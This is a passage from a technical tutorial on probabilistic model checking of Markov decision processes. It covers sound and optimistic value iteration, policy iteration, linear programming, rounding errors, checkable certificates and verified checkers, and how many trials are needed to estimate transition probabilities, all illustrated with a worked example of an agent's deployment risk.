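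$$m \le h_k + u_k\, m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \le \frac{h_k}{1-u_k}.$$

That state is unknown, so the program takes the largest such ratio over all undecided states. The upper bound for the initial state is $h_k$ plus $u_k$ times this ratio. The smallest ratio gives a lower bound in the same way.

For the state with two rare exits, $h_1 = 10^{-7}$ and $1 - u_1 = 2\times10^{-7}$. Their ratio is 0.5, so both bounds equal 0.5 after one update instead of 66 million. The gain is smaller when states differ greatly in risk. For the careful deployment agent, two updates give bounds of 0.0027 and 0.049 on a true probability of 0.004, because "faulty" is much more dangerous than "running". Quatmann and Katoen measured an average speed-up of about 20% on practical benchmarks. The method extends to MDPs, but it still requires collapsing end components.

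Optimistic value iteration, from Hartmanns and Kaminski, runs plain value iteration until the usual rule stops it. It then guesses an upper bound by adding a little to each value, and applies a Bellman update to the guess. If no value goes up, the fact about Bellman updates above proves that the guess is an upper bound. If any value goes up, the program may have to reject the guess and resume iterating from below with a smaller threshold before guessing again.

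In their worked example, the true maximum is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.05. Plain value iteration stops at 0.42, which is too low by more than the threshold. The program then tries 0.47 as an upper bound, but the next update raises it to 0.476, so the attempt fails. After five more updates from below, the lower value is 0.474 and the program tries 0.524. The next update lowers this to 0.519, which is therefore a proved upper bound.

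Optimistic value iteration takes little extra time when the plain version was already nearly right. On Orchard, Volk and colleagues timed plain value iteration at 0.015 seconds and the optimistic version at 0.018.

### Policy iteration and linear programming

Policy iteration searches over policies instead of refining values. It starts with any policy, computes the probability of harm in the induced Markov chain, and then switches each state to the action with the highest probability of harm under those values. It repeats these steps until the policy stops changing.

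The search starts from the careful deployment policy, which has values of 1/251 for "running" and 26/251 for "faulty". Deploying at once would raise the value for "running" from 0.0040 to 0.0104, and pressing on would raise the value for "faulty" from 0.104 to 0.2, so the policy switches to these actions. The new policy has values of 0.02 and 0.2, and the search ends because no other action raises either value. Each round yields a more dangerous policy and there are finitely many policies, so the algorithm terminates, though in the worst case it needs exponentially many rounds.

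The result is exact if the program solves every Markov chain exactly. With an approximate solver, the final error can be much larger than the solver's. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a small MDP. One action reaches the target with probability 0.1. The other usually returns to the start, but an agent that keeps choosing it reaches the target with probability 0.5. When the current policy is to take the first action, trying the second once and then following the current policy again gives a probability only slightly above 0.1. A tiny solver error can hide that difference and make the algorithm stop at 0.1.

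Linear programming turns the Bellman equation into inequalities and leaves the work to a general-purpose optimiser. For the deployment example, the problem is to minimise $x + y$ subject to

$$x \ge 0.1y, \quad x \ge 0.48x + 0.02y, \quad y \ge 0.2, \quad y \ge 0.9x + 0.1.$$

Any values that satisfy the inequalities are upper bounds on Pmax, and minimising them finds the smallest such bounds. This is the only method here whose running time is known to grow at most polynomially with the size of the model.

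Most optimisers accept a solution that violates the inequalities by up to a small tolerance. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, allows $10^{-6}$ by default. For the state with two rare exits, the inequality is $x \ge (1-2\times10^{-7})x + 10^{-7}$, and $x = 0$ violates it by only $10^{-7}$. Applied literally, the default tolerance would therefore allow $x = 0$, which would mean that harm is impossible.

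Hartmanns and colleagues built a family of MDPs that exposes these weaknesses together. From the start, a run can enter either of two chains of $n$ states, one ending in the target and the other in failure. At each state the agent can either try to move one step along the chain, with a 50% chance of falling back to the start, or jump to one of the two ends at random. The true maximum probability of reaching the target is 2/3, but jumping at every state gives 1/2 and looks best at first. With $n = 20$, or 41 states, plain value iteration returned 0.500 in both tools they tested. Policy iteration in Storm failed for $n$ above 20. The nine linear optimisers that use ordinary computer arithmetic each failed above some value of $n$ between 18 and 34, almost always by returning about 1/2. Tightening the tolerance only raised the $n$ at which failures began. Storm gave the correct answer with exact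 arithmetic, but took longer.

### How often the answers are wrong

The same paper compares the algorithms on 80 benchmark problems, using Storm and another model checker, mcsta. A result counted as wrong if it differed from the reference value by more than 0.1%. A run counted as having no result if it took longer than 15 minutes, ran out of memory or crashed. The table gives some of the outcomes.

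| Method | Correct | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain value iteration, Storm | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Plain value iteration, mcsta | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| Interval iteration, Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Optimistic value iteration, Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Exact policy iteration, Storm | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Linear programming with Gurobi, Storm | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Exact linear programming with SoPlex, Storm | 10 | 0 | 70 |

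Storm gave the five wrong answers with a stopping threshold of $10^{-6}$, a thousand times stricter than the test's 0.1% error tolerance. Hartmanns and colleagues deliberately included problems on which some algorithms fail, so these errors do not show how often an ordinary user would get a wrong answer. But Storm's sound methods made no errors on the same problems and solved slightly more of them, so there is little reason to prefer the plain method for a safety claim.

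Linear programming performed worst despite its theoretical advantage. Policy iteration with approximate solvers was often faster than the exact version, but most of those solvers produced 3 to 10 wrong results.

No method was best on every model. A separate set of 200 models came from a run-time monitor and estimate the risk of letting a system continue to operate. Plain value iteration was wrong on many of them, and policy iteration and linear programming did clearly better. These models contain many transitions back to the initial state, like the family with the two chains. An agent that retries after each failure would produce a similar structure. Hartmanns and colleagues recommend value iteration, preferably the optimistic version, as a default, and trying a few alternatives when a model is slow.

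Hartmanns and Kaminski presented optimistic value iteration as a method that doesn't need to collapse end components. But in the 2026 comparison's benchmarks, it failed to finish on several models with end components until the program collapsed them.

### Rounding

A mathematically sound method can still give a wrong result on a computer, because ordinary floating-point numbers have only about 16 significant digits. The processor rounds each result to the nearest number it can represent. Even the 0.1 in the deployment model has no exact binary form, so the program uses a very slightly larger number.

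Each error is tiny, but the errors can accumulate over millions of updates, and rounding to the nearest number can push an upper bound below the true value. Rounding can also stop a bound from improving. If the two rare exits each had probability $10^{-17}$ instead of $10^{-7}$, the probability of staying, $1 - 2\times10^{-17}$, would round to exactly 1, and the upper sequence would stay at 1.

Directed rounding prevents rounding errors from producing a false bound. Processors that follow IEEE 754, the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic, can round every result up or every result down. The program rounds up throughout the upper sequence and down throughout the lower one, including when it reads in the transition probabilities. Because the updates only multiply, add and compare non-negative numbers, an upper bound rounded up remains an upper bound. The interval may be a little wider,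 and in extreme cases may stop shrinking, but it still contains the true value. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, implemented interval iteration this way and proved the program correct.

Exact arithmetic with fractions avoids rounding, but the fractions get longer. In the deployment example, the first four values from above are 0.5, 0.26, 0.1358 and 0.071864, and the number of digits keeps increasing until the sequence settles. PRISM has an exact mode, which its manual describes as limited to relatively small models.

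Rational search, available in Storm, does most of its work in floating point. It runs ordinary value iteration, looks for a simple fraction near each result, such as 1/251 near 0.003984, and checks with exact arithmetic whether the fractions solve the equations. If they don't, it continues iterating. It was never wrong on the 80 benchmarks, but it solved only 25 of them within the time limit.

Ordinary programming mistakes can also cause errors. In mcsta, interval iteration gave 12 wrong answers and sound value iteration 13, both more than the plain method they were meant to improve on. Hartmanns and colleagues attribute this at least partly to bugs in the code that collapses end components. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) also name errors in external software, such as commercial optimisers, as a risk.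 In response, they have the model checker produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

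## Certificates that let others check a bound

Anyone who relies on a computed bound has to trust the software that computed it. Chatterjee and colleagues name four sources of error in model checkers: ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms or shortcuts, rounding, and faults in outside software such as commercial optimisers. A user who sees only the number 0.02 cannot tell whether any of these affected it.

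A certificate delivered with a bound lets a separate, simpler program check the bound, which reduces the need to trust the software that computed it. The developer of a system can compute a bound with any software, however complicated, and a customer or regulator can check it without running or seeing that software. Competitions between SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula can be made true, already use such checkers.

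### One update is enough

For an upper bound on Pmax, the certificate $x$ assigns each state a number between 0 and 1. The checker applies one Bellman update $B$ and accepts the certificate if no number goes up. Optimistic value iteration uses the same test to confirm its guesses, and the argument about expected scores shows why the test works. Another proof compares $x$ with $v_k$, the values after $k$ rounds of value iteration.

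1. An update always gives harm states the value 1, so a certificate that passes must have 1 there too. Value iteration starts from 1 in the harm states and 0 elsewhere, so $v_0 \le x$ in every state.
2. Raising the inputs of an update never lowers its outputs, because the update only multiplies by probabilities, adds and takes a maximum. If $v_k \le x$, then $v_{k+1} = B(v_k) \le B(x)$.
3. The checker has confirmed that $B(x) \le x$, so $v_{k+1} \le x$ as well.
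4. By repeating steps 2 and 3, we find that value iteration never rises above $x$. Its values approach Pmax, so Pmax is at most $x$ in every state.

The rule is a special case of the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which applies to any function on a suitably ordered set, provided the function's outputs never fall when its inputs rise.

Suppose someone claims that the worst-case probability of harm in the deployment example is at most 0.03, and supplies the values 0.03 for "running", 0.25 for "faulty", 0 for "done" and 1 for "harm". From "running", deploying at once gives $0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.025$ and deploying in stages gives $0.48 \times 0.03 + 0.02 \times 0.25 = 0.0194$. Both are below 0.03. From "faulty", pressing on gives 0.2 and rolling back gives 0.127, both below 0.25. The other two states do not change, so the bound of 0.03 holds.

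A claim of 0.01 for "running" with 0.2 for "faulty" fails, because deploying at once gives 0.02. No other value for "faulty" would make the 0.01 claim work, because "running" passes only if that value is at most 0.1, and "faulty" passes only if it is at least 0.2.

A certificate can also fail when the bound is true. The values 0.03 and 0.5 are both correct upper bounds, but with these values deploying at once gives 0.05, which is more than 0.03. A rejection therefore shows only that this certificate is invalid. Every true bound has a certificate that passes, since the exact values of Pmax always pass.

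Waiting caused trouble for interval iteration but doesn't here. If the agent can stay in "running", the update for that state also includes the old value, 0.03, and the maximum still does not exceed that value. The checker needs no information about end components.

### Lower bounds need a proof of progress

An upper bound of 0.03 might be far above the true worst case, and a lower bound on Pmax would show how large the gap could be. Lower bounds can also show that a system breaks a requirement, or that an agent will finish its job with at least a given probability.

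Reversing the test, so that it accepts the values if none of them goes down, would allow false claims. For example, the value 1 for every state passes because it solves the Bellman equations, although Pmax is a smaller solution. The reversed test shows only that the values are no higher than the largest solution.

Chatterjee and colleagues solve this by adding a ranking function, which gives each state a rank. Harm states have rank 0. Any other state's rank may be infinite, and must be at least one more than the rank of some state it can move to. A finite rank therefore shows that the state can reach harm, and only states with a finite rank may have a positive value. Since "done" leads only to itself, its rank must be at least one more than its own rank. Only infinity satisfies this, so the value of "done" must be 0.

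For a lower bound on Pmax, the action that can lead to a lower rank must also keep the value from falling. For example, suppose "running" has value 0.015 and rank 2, and "faulty" has value 0.18 and rank 1. In "running", deploying at once gives 0.018, which is above 0.015, and can lead to "faulty". In "faulty", pressing on gives 0.2, which is above 0.18, and can lead to "harm". Both states pass, so the worst-case probability of harm from "running" is at least 0.015.

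Now suppose the agent can wait, and someone claims a worst case of at least 0.5 from "running". The values 0.5 for "running" and 0.55 for "faulty" pass the reversed test, because waiting keeps "running" at 0.5 and rolling back gives "faulty" $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55$. But waiting is the only action that keeps the value of "running" from falling, and waiting never brings the agent closer to harm. The rank of "running" must therefore be infinite, so the checker rejects the claim.

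The condition is stricter for a lower bound on Pmin, where every available action must have some chance of leading to a lower rank. If an agent can wait forever, no certificate can prove a positive lower bound on its probability of finishing its job. The true minimum is zero, because one possible policy is never to start. Chatterjee and colleagues provide similar certificates for expected rewards, which can represent average costs or running times.

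### Producing certificates in practice

Exact algorithms produce the values for a certificate as a by-product, because exact values don't change under an update. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic makes this harder. Suppose a program stores the correct values for the deployment example, 0.02 and 0.2, as floating-point numbers. The stored version of 0.2 is too high by about $1.1\times10^{-17}$. An exact update carries a tenth of that error over to "running", whose stored value of 0.02 is too high by only $0.4\times10^{-18}$. The update therefore raises "running" by about $0.7\times10^{-18}$, and the checker must reject the certificate.

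Chatterjee and colleagues extended Storm to produce certificates and tried two remedies for interval iteration, directed rounding and smoothing. Smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of the old value and its update. In the example, the plain upper sequence for "faulty" settles at 0.2 after five updates, which leaves no room for rounding errors. With 90% of the weight on the old value, the sequence approaches 0.2 without reaching it, so the next update can still lower the value. However, smoothing slows convergence.

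In the experiments, Storm had to certify both a lower and an upper bound for every state, with a relative difference of at most $10^{-6}$. Each run was limited to 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Method | Valid | Invalid | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact policy iteration | 351 | 0 | 96 |
| Interval iteration, ordinary rounding | 171 | 225 | 51 |
| Interval iteration, directed rounding | 249 | 147 | 51 |
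| Interval iteration, 90% smoothing | 340 | 35 | 72 |
| Interval iteration, directed rounding and 5% smoothing | 338 | 44 | 65 |

Each row adds up to 447 problems, but the benchmark description lists 366 problems from a standard collection and 71 others, for a total of 437. The conference version (Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) has the same unexplained discrepancy.

Exact policy iteration and the method in the last row together certified 396 of the 447 problems. Each solved many problems that the other could not.

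With ordinary rounding, more than half of the certificates from interval iteration were invalid, but the bounds were not necessarily far off. An error in the eighteenth decimal place is enough for a rejection, as the example with 0.02 and 0.2 shows. Directed rounding alone still left 147 invalid certificates, possibly in part because Storm first converted the transition probabilities to the nearest floating-point numbers, while the checker used the exact fractions. The task was also harder than certifying most safety claims, which need only an upper bound and can usually allow some slack. In the deployment example, raising the value for "running" to 0.0200001 makes the certificate pass.

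Producing certificates usually made exact policy iteration take up to twice as long and interval iteration 1.5 to 4 times as long. Storm usually finished within a minute on models with up to $10^5$ states and usually timed out above $10^7$. Parker's factory model with seven jobs has 41.6 million states, so it would probably be too large. A decision diagram can store that model compactly, but the certificates list a number for every state. Chatterjee and colleagues leave certificates for such compressed models to future work.

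Storm can check its own certificates, which helped its developers find and fix bugs while they were adding the feature. For independent checking, Chatterjee and colleagues wrote a separate program and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of the mathematical proofs users write in it. A small core of Isabelle does this checking, so bugs in the rest of the software cannot lead to false theorems. The certificate checker uses exact fractions, which rules out rounding errors. It usually took a few seconds for models with up to $10^5$ states and less than 30 seconds for models with up to $10^6$. Much of that time went into reading the files. With exact policy iteration, running the checker roughly doubled the time needed to solve the problem and produce the certificate, and some further runs exceeded the time or memory limit. *Artifact*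 (2025), a public archive, contains the checker and its proofs.

### Proving the algorithm correct instead

One can prove once that the program always computes correct bounds, instead of checking each result. Kohlen and colleagues did this for interval iteration, also in Isabelle/HOL. They first proved that the algorithm gives correct bounds when it uses real numbers, then added implementation details in stages, proving at each stage that the bounds remained correct. The result is a program in LLVM, a low-level language that a compiler turns into machine code.

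Writing proofs that a computer can check also exposes mistakes that human readers miss. According to Kohlen and colleagues, the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has an omission that affects only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark collection. Their proof also fills a gap in the original argument for interval iteration, which claimed without giving details that collapsing end components preserves the probabilities.

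Kohlen and colleagues built the verified program into mcsta and ran it on 49 problems with between $10^6$ and $10^8$ states. It was about as fast as the two unverified versions they compared it with, and no run reached the ten-minute time limit. These sizes extend past $10^7$ states, above which producing certificates usually timed out, but the times cover only interval iteration, not building the model. The proof guarantees that the true probability lies between the two bounds, but not that floating-point bounds get close together. In the experiments, they always came within $10^{-6}$ of each other.

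The proof covers only one algorithm, and not yet the whole calculation. The program expects a model whose end components have already been collapsed, and the mcsta code that collapses them is still unverified. Hartmanns and colleagues partly attributed mcsta's wrong answers to this step. For Pmax, a mistake there could produce a false bound despite the proof. A certificate for an upper bound would expose such a mistake if the checker used the original model.

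Certificates also let developers change the solver without redoing any proofs. Winkler and Katoen (2023), in *Certificates for Probabilistic Pushdown Automata via Optimistic Value Iteration*, argue that model checkers are often too complex to verify in full, whereas a certificate checker is much simpler. The certificate checker must read the whole model and a value for every state, which Kohlen and colleagues think may limit its speed. For very large models, a verified algorithm is currently more practical. But when outsiders need to check a bound, a certificate means they don't have to trust that the developer ran the verified program.

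### Farkas certificates and witnesses

Funke, Jantsch and Baier introduced Farkas certificates for MDPs in 2020, before the fixed-point certificates of 2025. They are named after a theorem about when systems of linear inequalities have solutions. A Farkas certificate is a solution to a set of inequalities derived from the model. For an upper bound on Pmax, these are essentially the inequalities in the linear program for the deployment example, so the check is much the same as a Bellman update.

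The approaches differ in how they handle end components. The original Farkas certificates only work for models without them, which would exclude any agent that can wait or retry without risk. Jantsch later removed this restriction by certifying the complete list of the model's maximal end components. Chatterjee and colleagues instead use certificates that need at most one ranking function, and none for upper bounds. They also note that the work on Farkas certificates did not include a verified checker.

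A list of a million numbers may prove that a system is dangerous without helping anyone understand why. A witnessing subsystem is a part of the model that breaks the requirement by itself. In the deployment example, the states "running", "faulty" and "harm" are enough to break the requirement that harm has probability at most 0.01. An agent that deploys at once and presses on reaches harm with probability $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$, whatever happens in the rest of the model. This subsystem leaves out only "done", but in a large model a subsystem could narrow an engineer's search to a few states out of thousands. Checking a subsystem takes more work than checking a certificate, because someone still has to calculate the probability of harm within it.

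Path abstraction is another way to explain a failed requirement, so far only for Markov chains. It replaces the paths through a chosen set of states with direct transitions that have the same total probability, much like the removal of "faulty" described earlier. A user can apply it to one part of the model at a time to find a smaller set of paths that breaks the requirement. *DTMC Model Checking by Path Abstraction Revisited* (Hartmanns and Modderman, 2025) proved, in about six dense pages, that abstracting in stages gives the same final probability as abstracting all at once. *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (Hartmanns and Modderman, 2026) checked those proofs in Isabelle/HOL and extended the method to expected rewards. It provides a verified abstract version of the algorithm but not yet an efficient program.

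### Certificates for other requirements

Users often want more than a bound on harm, since a policy that does nothing can be perfectly safe. In *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025) certify combinations of requirements, such as that a server answers every request with probability above 0.9 and fails with probability below 0.01. Their method also covers requirements about behaviour that goes on forever, such as that a robot keeps returning to its charging station. To check these, they find the model's end components and work out which requirements an agent can satisfy by staying in each one. They certify these steps as well as the final probabilities, and can also certify that no policy meets all the requirements.

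A certificate can also serve as a set of instructions for an agent. In the deployment example, take the values 0.012 for "running" and 0.12 for "faulty", and allow only actions that do not raise them:

| State | Action | Value after the action | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "running" | at once | 0.012 | yes |
| "running" | in stages | 0.0082 | yes |
| "faulty" | press on | 0.2 | no |
| "faulty" | roll back | 0.1108 | yes |

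Any policy that uses only the allowed actions causes harm with probability at most 0.012, however it switches between the two ways of deploying. The true worst case among these policies is 1/91, or about 0.011.

*Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for games in which the environment makes some of the choices. Its certificates describe a large class of strategies that keep the system in a safe region with at least a given probability, whatever the environment does. They also include rules that prevent the agent from staying safe by never doing its job. The agent can then choose among the permitted actions at run time, when it knows more about its situation. The method can miss strategies that would work, because Baier and colleagues preferred simple rules based on the current state to complete ones. So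 far they have a proof-of-concept program.

Recursive programs, which can call themselves, are harder to certify. Their models can have infinitely many states because the program stores every unfinished call. Suppose a program stops with probability 0.5 and otherwise calls itself twice. The probability $x$ that it eventually finishes satisfies $x = 0.5 + 0.5x^2$. A certificate for an upper bound must satisfy $0.5 + 0.5x^2 \le x$, which rearranges to $(x-1)^2 \le 0$, so only the exact value, 1, passes. In other programs the exact probability may be irrational, and a file cannot store all its digits. Winkler and Katoen identify when usable certificates with ordinary fractions exist and extend optimistic value iteration to find them.

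### What users still have to trust

The verified checker takes a list of states, actions and transition probabilities, but people usually write models in a language such as PRISM's. Storm's translation from that language into the list is unverified, and so are the programs that write and read the files. If the translation dropped an action, the checker could accept a bound for an MDP in which the agent had fewer options than the modeller intended. A user could build the model with both PRISM and Storm and compare the results, which might expose a bug in one of the tools but would not prove the translation correct.

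Kohlen and colleagues depend on similar parts of mcsta. Their proof assumes that the program receives a well-formed MDP, and they note that a bug in the parser could invalidate the guarantee. They also rely on a small amount of unverified code that converts each probability from a fraction into two floating-point numbers, one rounded down and one rounded up. With either approach, users have to trust Isabelle's core, the compiler and the computer.

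No checker can detect that a modeller entered the wrong number. If someone typed 0.01 instead of 0.1 for the chance that deploying at once goes wrong, and adjusted the chance of success to match, the model's worst case would fall from 1/50 to 1/130. The values 1/130 for "running" and 1/5 for "faulty" would then pass the check.

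## Where the transition probabilities come from

In the deployment example, the 0.1 chance that deploying at once goes wrong is invented. For a real system, someone has to supply a probability for every transition, and errors in these numbers carry over into the bound on harm.

Some probabilities are known because people set them. A fair die shows each face with probability 1/6, and the designer of a randomised protocol chooses the odds of every coin flip. For hardware, engineers use failure records. If disks of one type fail about once in a million hours of use, a modeller using one-hour steps can set the probability of failure to $10^{-6}$ per step, although the same disks may fail more often in a hotter room. Where no records exist, a modeller can ask experts. Their answers are often ranges, such as "between 5% and 20% of rushed changes break something", and come with no statistical guarantee.

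The last way to get the probabilities is to run the system many times and count how often each transition occurs. Anyone who models a software agent will probably need this method, since no manufacturer publishes an agent's failure rates. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026), for example, estimates a Markov chain from recorded runs of language-model agents.

### How many trials a number needs

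Suppose a team deploys at once $n$ times and counts the faults. If the trials are independent, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the observed share of faults differs from the true probability by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, this has to be at most 0.05, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 18{,}444.4,$$

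or 18,445 trials. Each extra decimal place multiplies the number by 100.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval instead, which needs at most 9,701 trials for the same precision. It uses the exact distribution of the number of faults, and excludes any fault probability under which a count at least as high, or at least as low, as the observed one would be too unlikely. The advantage grows when faults are rare. For 100 faults in 1,000 deployments, Hoeffding's inequality gives a range of 0.057 to 0.143, while Clopper–Pearson gives about 0.082 to 0.120.

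Claims about severe harm involve much smaller probabilities. If the true probability of failure is above $10^{-6}$, the chance that all $n$ trials succeed is below $(1-10^{-6})^n$, which falls to 5% at about 3 million trials. Supporting "at most $10^{-6}$" with 95% confidence therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure, or 82 years at 100 deployments a day. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million.

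The textbook interval, which is the observed share plus or minus about two standard errors, fails badly for rare events. If just ten trials produce no failures, the estimated standard error is 0, so the formula gives an interval from 0 to 0. Budde and colleagues call a method unsound if its intervals miss the true value more often than the stated confidence allows. Of the ten tools they surveyed that let the user choose the width of the interval, eight, including PRISM's simulator, did not use a sound method by default.

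### Ranges instead of numbers

A modeller who has ranges can put them directly into an interval MDP. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) describes this as a set of MDPs that differ only in their transition probabilities. The checker looks for the highest probability of harm under any policy in any of these MDPs. Both PRISM and Storm can compute it by robust value iteration, which works like ordinary value iteration except that each update first picks the worst probabilities for every action:

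1. Give every successor the lowest probability in its range.
2. Add the probability that is left over to the successor with the highest current value, until it reaches the top of its range.
3. Go on to the successor with the next highest value, until the probabilities add up to 1.

In the deployment example, suppose the probability that deploying at once leads to "faulty" lies between 0.05 and 0.20, and the probability that pressing on leads to "harm" lies between 0.1 and 0.3. In the first round, "faulty" gets the value 0.3 from pressing on. In the second round, "running" gets $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$ from deploying at once. The third round changes nothing, so Pmax is 0.06, up from 0.02.

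Picking the worst probabilities takes more work when an action has three successors. Suppose that deploying in stages leads to "done" with probability 0.4 to 0.6, back to "running" with 0.4 to 0.6, and to "faulty" with 0.01 to 0.04. The lowest values add up to 0.81, which leaves 0.19 to distribute. "Faulty" is the most dangerous successor, so it gets 0.03, which brings it to its maximum of 0.04. "Running" gets the remaining 0.16, which brings it to 0.56, and "done" stays at 0.4. The average is $0.04 \times 0.3 + 0.56 \times 0.06 = 0.0456$, so deploying at once is still the more dangerous choice.

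Robust value iteration approaches its result from below, so stopping it early can again understate harm. The one-update test for certificates still works if the checker uses the worst-case probabilities in the update.

With the most favourable probabilities instead, Pmax in the original example is 1/191, or about 0.005. Given the data, the true worst case is therefore between 0.005 and 0.06. The careful policy never deploys at once or presses on, so its risk is still exactly 1/251, which shows that blocking an action also removes the need to measure its probabilities.

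Small ranges in the transition probabilities can have large effects when a run passes through many uncertain steps. Volk and colleagues tested this on the Orchard game by letting the probability of each die face vary by up to 1/36 from 1/6. The best chance of winning, 0.631 with a fair die, then ranged from 0.432 to 0.796. They note that this uncertainty matters much more than how well the players choose their fruit. If winning represented harm, a one-sixth relative error in the face probabilities would raise the bound by about a quarter.

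### From one transition to the whole bound

A model with 100 ranges, each at 95% confidence, would have about five wrong ranges on average. The usual remedy is based on the union bound, by which the probability that at least one range misses its true value is at most the sum of each range's probability of missing. So if each of $N$ ranges misses with probability at most $0.05/N$, all $N$ together have at least 95% confidence. If no range misses, the real MDP is one of those the interval MDP covers, and the bound on harm applies to it.

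The number of trials needed for higher confidence grows only with the logarithm of $N$. With a million ranges, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 87,500 trials per action for a precision of 0.01, less than five times the number for a single range. The total becomes large because every action in every state needs its own set of trials.

A model can also greatly reduce the number of trials needed to bound the probability of rare harm. Suppose about 3,700 trials of deploying at once produce no faults, and 3,700 quick repairs of faulty systems produce no harm. Then the probability of a fault and the probability that a quick repair causes harm are each at most 0.001, each with 97.5% confidence. For an agent that deploys at once and presses on, the probability of harm is the product of the two, so it is at most $10^{-6}$ with 95% confidence. This takes 7,400 trials instead of 3 million. The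 calculation assumes that the faults the team created for the repair trials are like those that deployment causes. If the dangerous faults are of a kind nobody created in the tests, multiplying the two probabilities is invalid.

Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, reduce the number of samples further by estimating fewer probabilities. An action with two successors needs only one range, since the other follows from it. Moves inside an end component need no ranges, because an agent can reach any exit whatever the exact probabilities are. Combined with better intervals, this cut the samples needed by factors of 2 to 134 on nine benchmark problems. For one question about the Zeroconf protocol, 455 samples gave at least the precision that had previously taken 61,140.

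### When small errors matter most

In the state with two rare exits, where harm and safety each have probability $10^{-7}$ per step, the probability of eventual harm is very sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities. If a learned model has $0.5\times10^{-7}$ for harm and $1.5\times10^{-7}$ for safety, the probability of eventual harm drops from 0.5 to 0.25. Estimating each transition probability to within 0.01 is useless for such a model.

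Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020), in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*, measure this sensitivity with a quantity they call conditioning. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning within a stated error with a stated confidence.) Consider all the states from which harm is still possible but has not happened. For each one, find the probability that within $\ell$ steps the run either reaches harm or gets to a state from which it cannot. The conditioning, $\mathrm{Cond}$, is the lowest of these probabilities. If the errors in the transition probabilities out of any one state add up to at most $\eta$, and the learned chain has the same transitions as the real one, then

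$$|\text{learned probability of harm} - \text{true probability}| < \frac{\ell\,\eta}{\mathrm{Cond}}.$$

For the careful deployment agent and $\ell = 1$, the conditioning is 0.1, because rolling back settles the outcome only a tenth of the time, so the error in the result is less than ten times $\eta$. For the state with two rare exits, the conditioning is $2\times10^{-7}$, and an error below 0.01 requires $\eta$ to be about $2\times10^{-9}$. By Hoeffding's inequality, that would take more than $10^{17}$ observed steps. Watching 9,701 complete runs takes only about $5\times10^{10}$ steps, but answers just that one question.

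Learning a model that is accurate for many questions can take far more data than learning one that is accurate for a single question. Bazille and colleagues tested a 64-state model of nine components that fail and get repaired, and allowed an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence. Estimating the probability of total failure before the system returns to its initial state took 1,386 observed events on average. Learning a model accurate for every property in CTL, a logic like PCTL but without probabilities, took 1,872,863. Some of those properties concern what happens after all nine components fail, so the data must include many visits to this rare state. Learning a 200-state chain with no rare states took only 79,823 events.

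These counts rely on a stopping rule called the Chen bound, which Meggendorfer and colleagues doubt is correct. In repeated tests on two three-state chains, the learned failure probability was within the allowed error at least 995 times out of 1,000, but this does not prove the rule correct in general.

Even an accurate learned model can give the wrong yes-or-no answer. In the deployment example, `P<=0.02 [F "harm"]` is true, but it becomes false if an estimate is too high by any amount. Bazille and colleagues therefore exclude PCTL from their guarantee. A user of a learned model should choose a threshold somewhat above the expected value.

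### Transitions and actions nobody has tried

A simple frequency estimate gives probability 0 to any transition that never occurred in the sample. If one of those transitions leads to harm, the learned model may show no risk. Laplace smoothing avoids the zero by adding a small number to every count. For example, if the only outcomes are success and failure, and 100 trials produce no failures, adding 1 to each count gives an estimated failure probability of 1/102. But smoothing only works if the modeller knows which transitions are possible, and the result is still an estimate, not an upper bound.

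*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that no number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible. After 10,000 trials of waiting without any harm, the probability that waiting causes harm could still be as high as 0.0003. An interval MDP must therefore include probabilities above zero in its interval for that harm, and if the agent can wait forever, Pmax becomes 1.

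The paper deals with the problem by assuming either that the modeller knows which transitions exist or that every existing transition has at least some minimum probability. With a minimum of 0.001, about 3,000 trials are enough to see any given transition at least once with 95% confidence. Either assumption makes it possible to compute a shield from the learned model that is sound for the real MDP with the stated confidence. For severe harm, though, the minimum is hard to justify, because the most concerning transitions may have tiny probabilities. It is better to use knowledge of the system's design to determine which transitions exist. For example, an agent without a password for the database cannot overwrite it by waiting.

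Actions that nobody has tried are an even bigger problem for a bound that covers every policy. With no data on an action, the probability of reaching each possible successor could be anything from 0 to 1. If harm is one of those successors, the worst case for that action is certain harm. To prove that pressing on is fairly safe, a team has to try it many times, which it would want to do only in a test environment. Meggendorfer and colleagues assume that the learner may sample any part of the system, including unsafe states.

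*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a fixed set of past data. It builds an interval MDP, whose ranges of transition probabilities contain the true values with a chosen confidence, and computes a shield from the worst probabilities in those ranges. No one has to take new risks to collect data, but an action that appears rarely in the data gets a wide range, so the shield may block it even if it is safe.

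### Writing the bound as a formula

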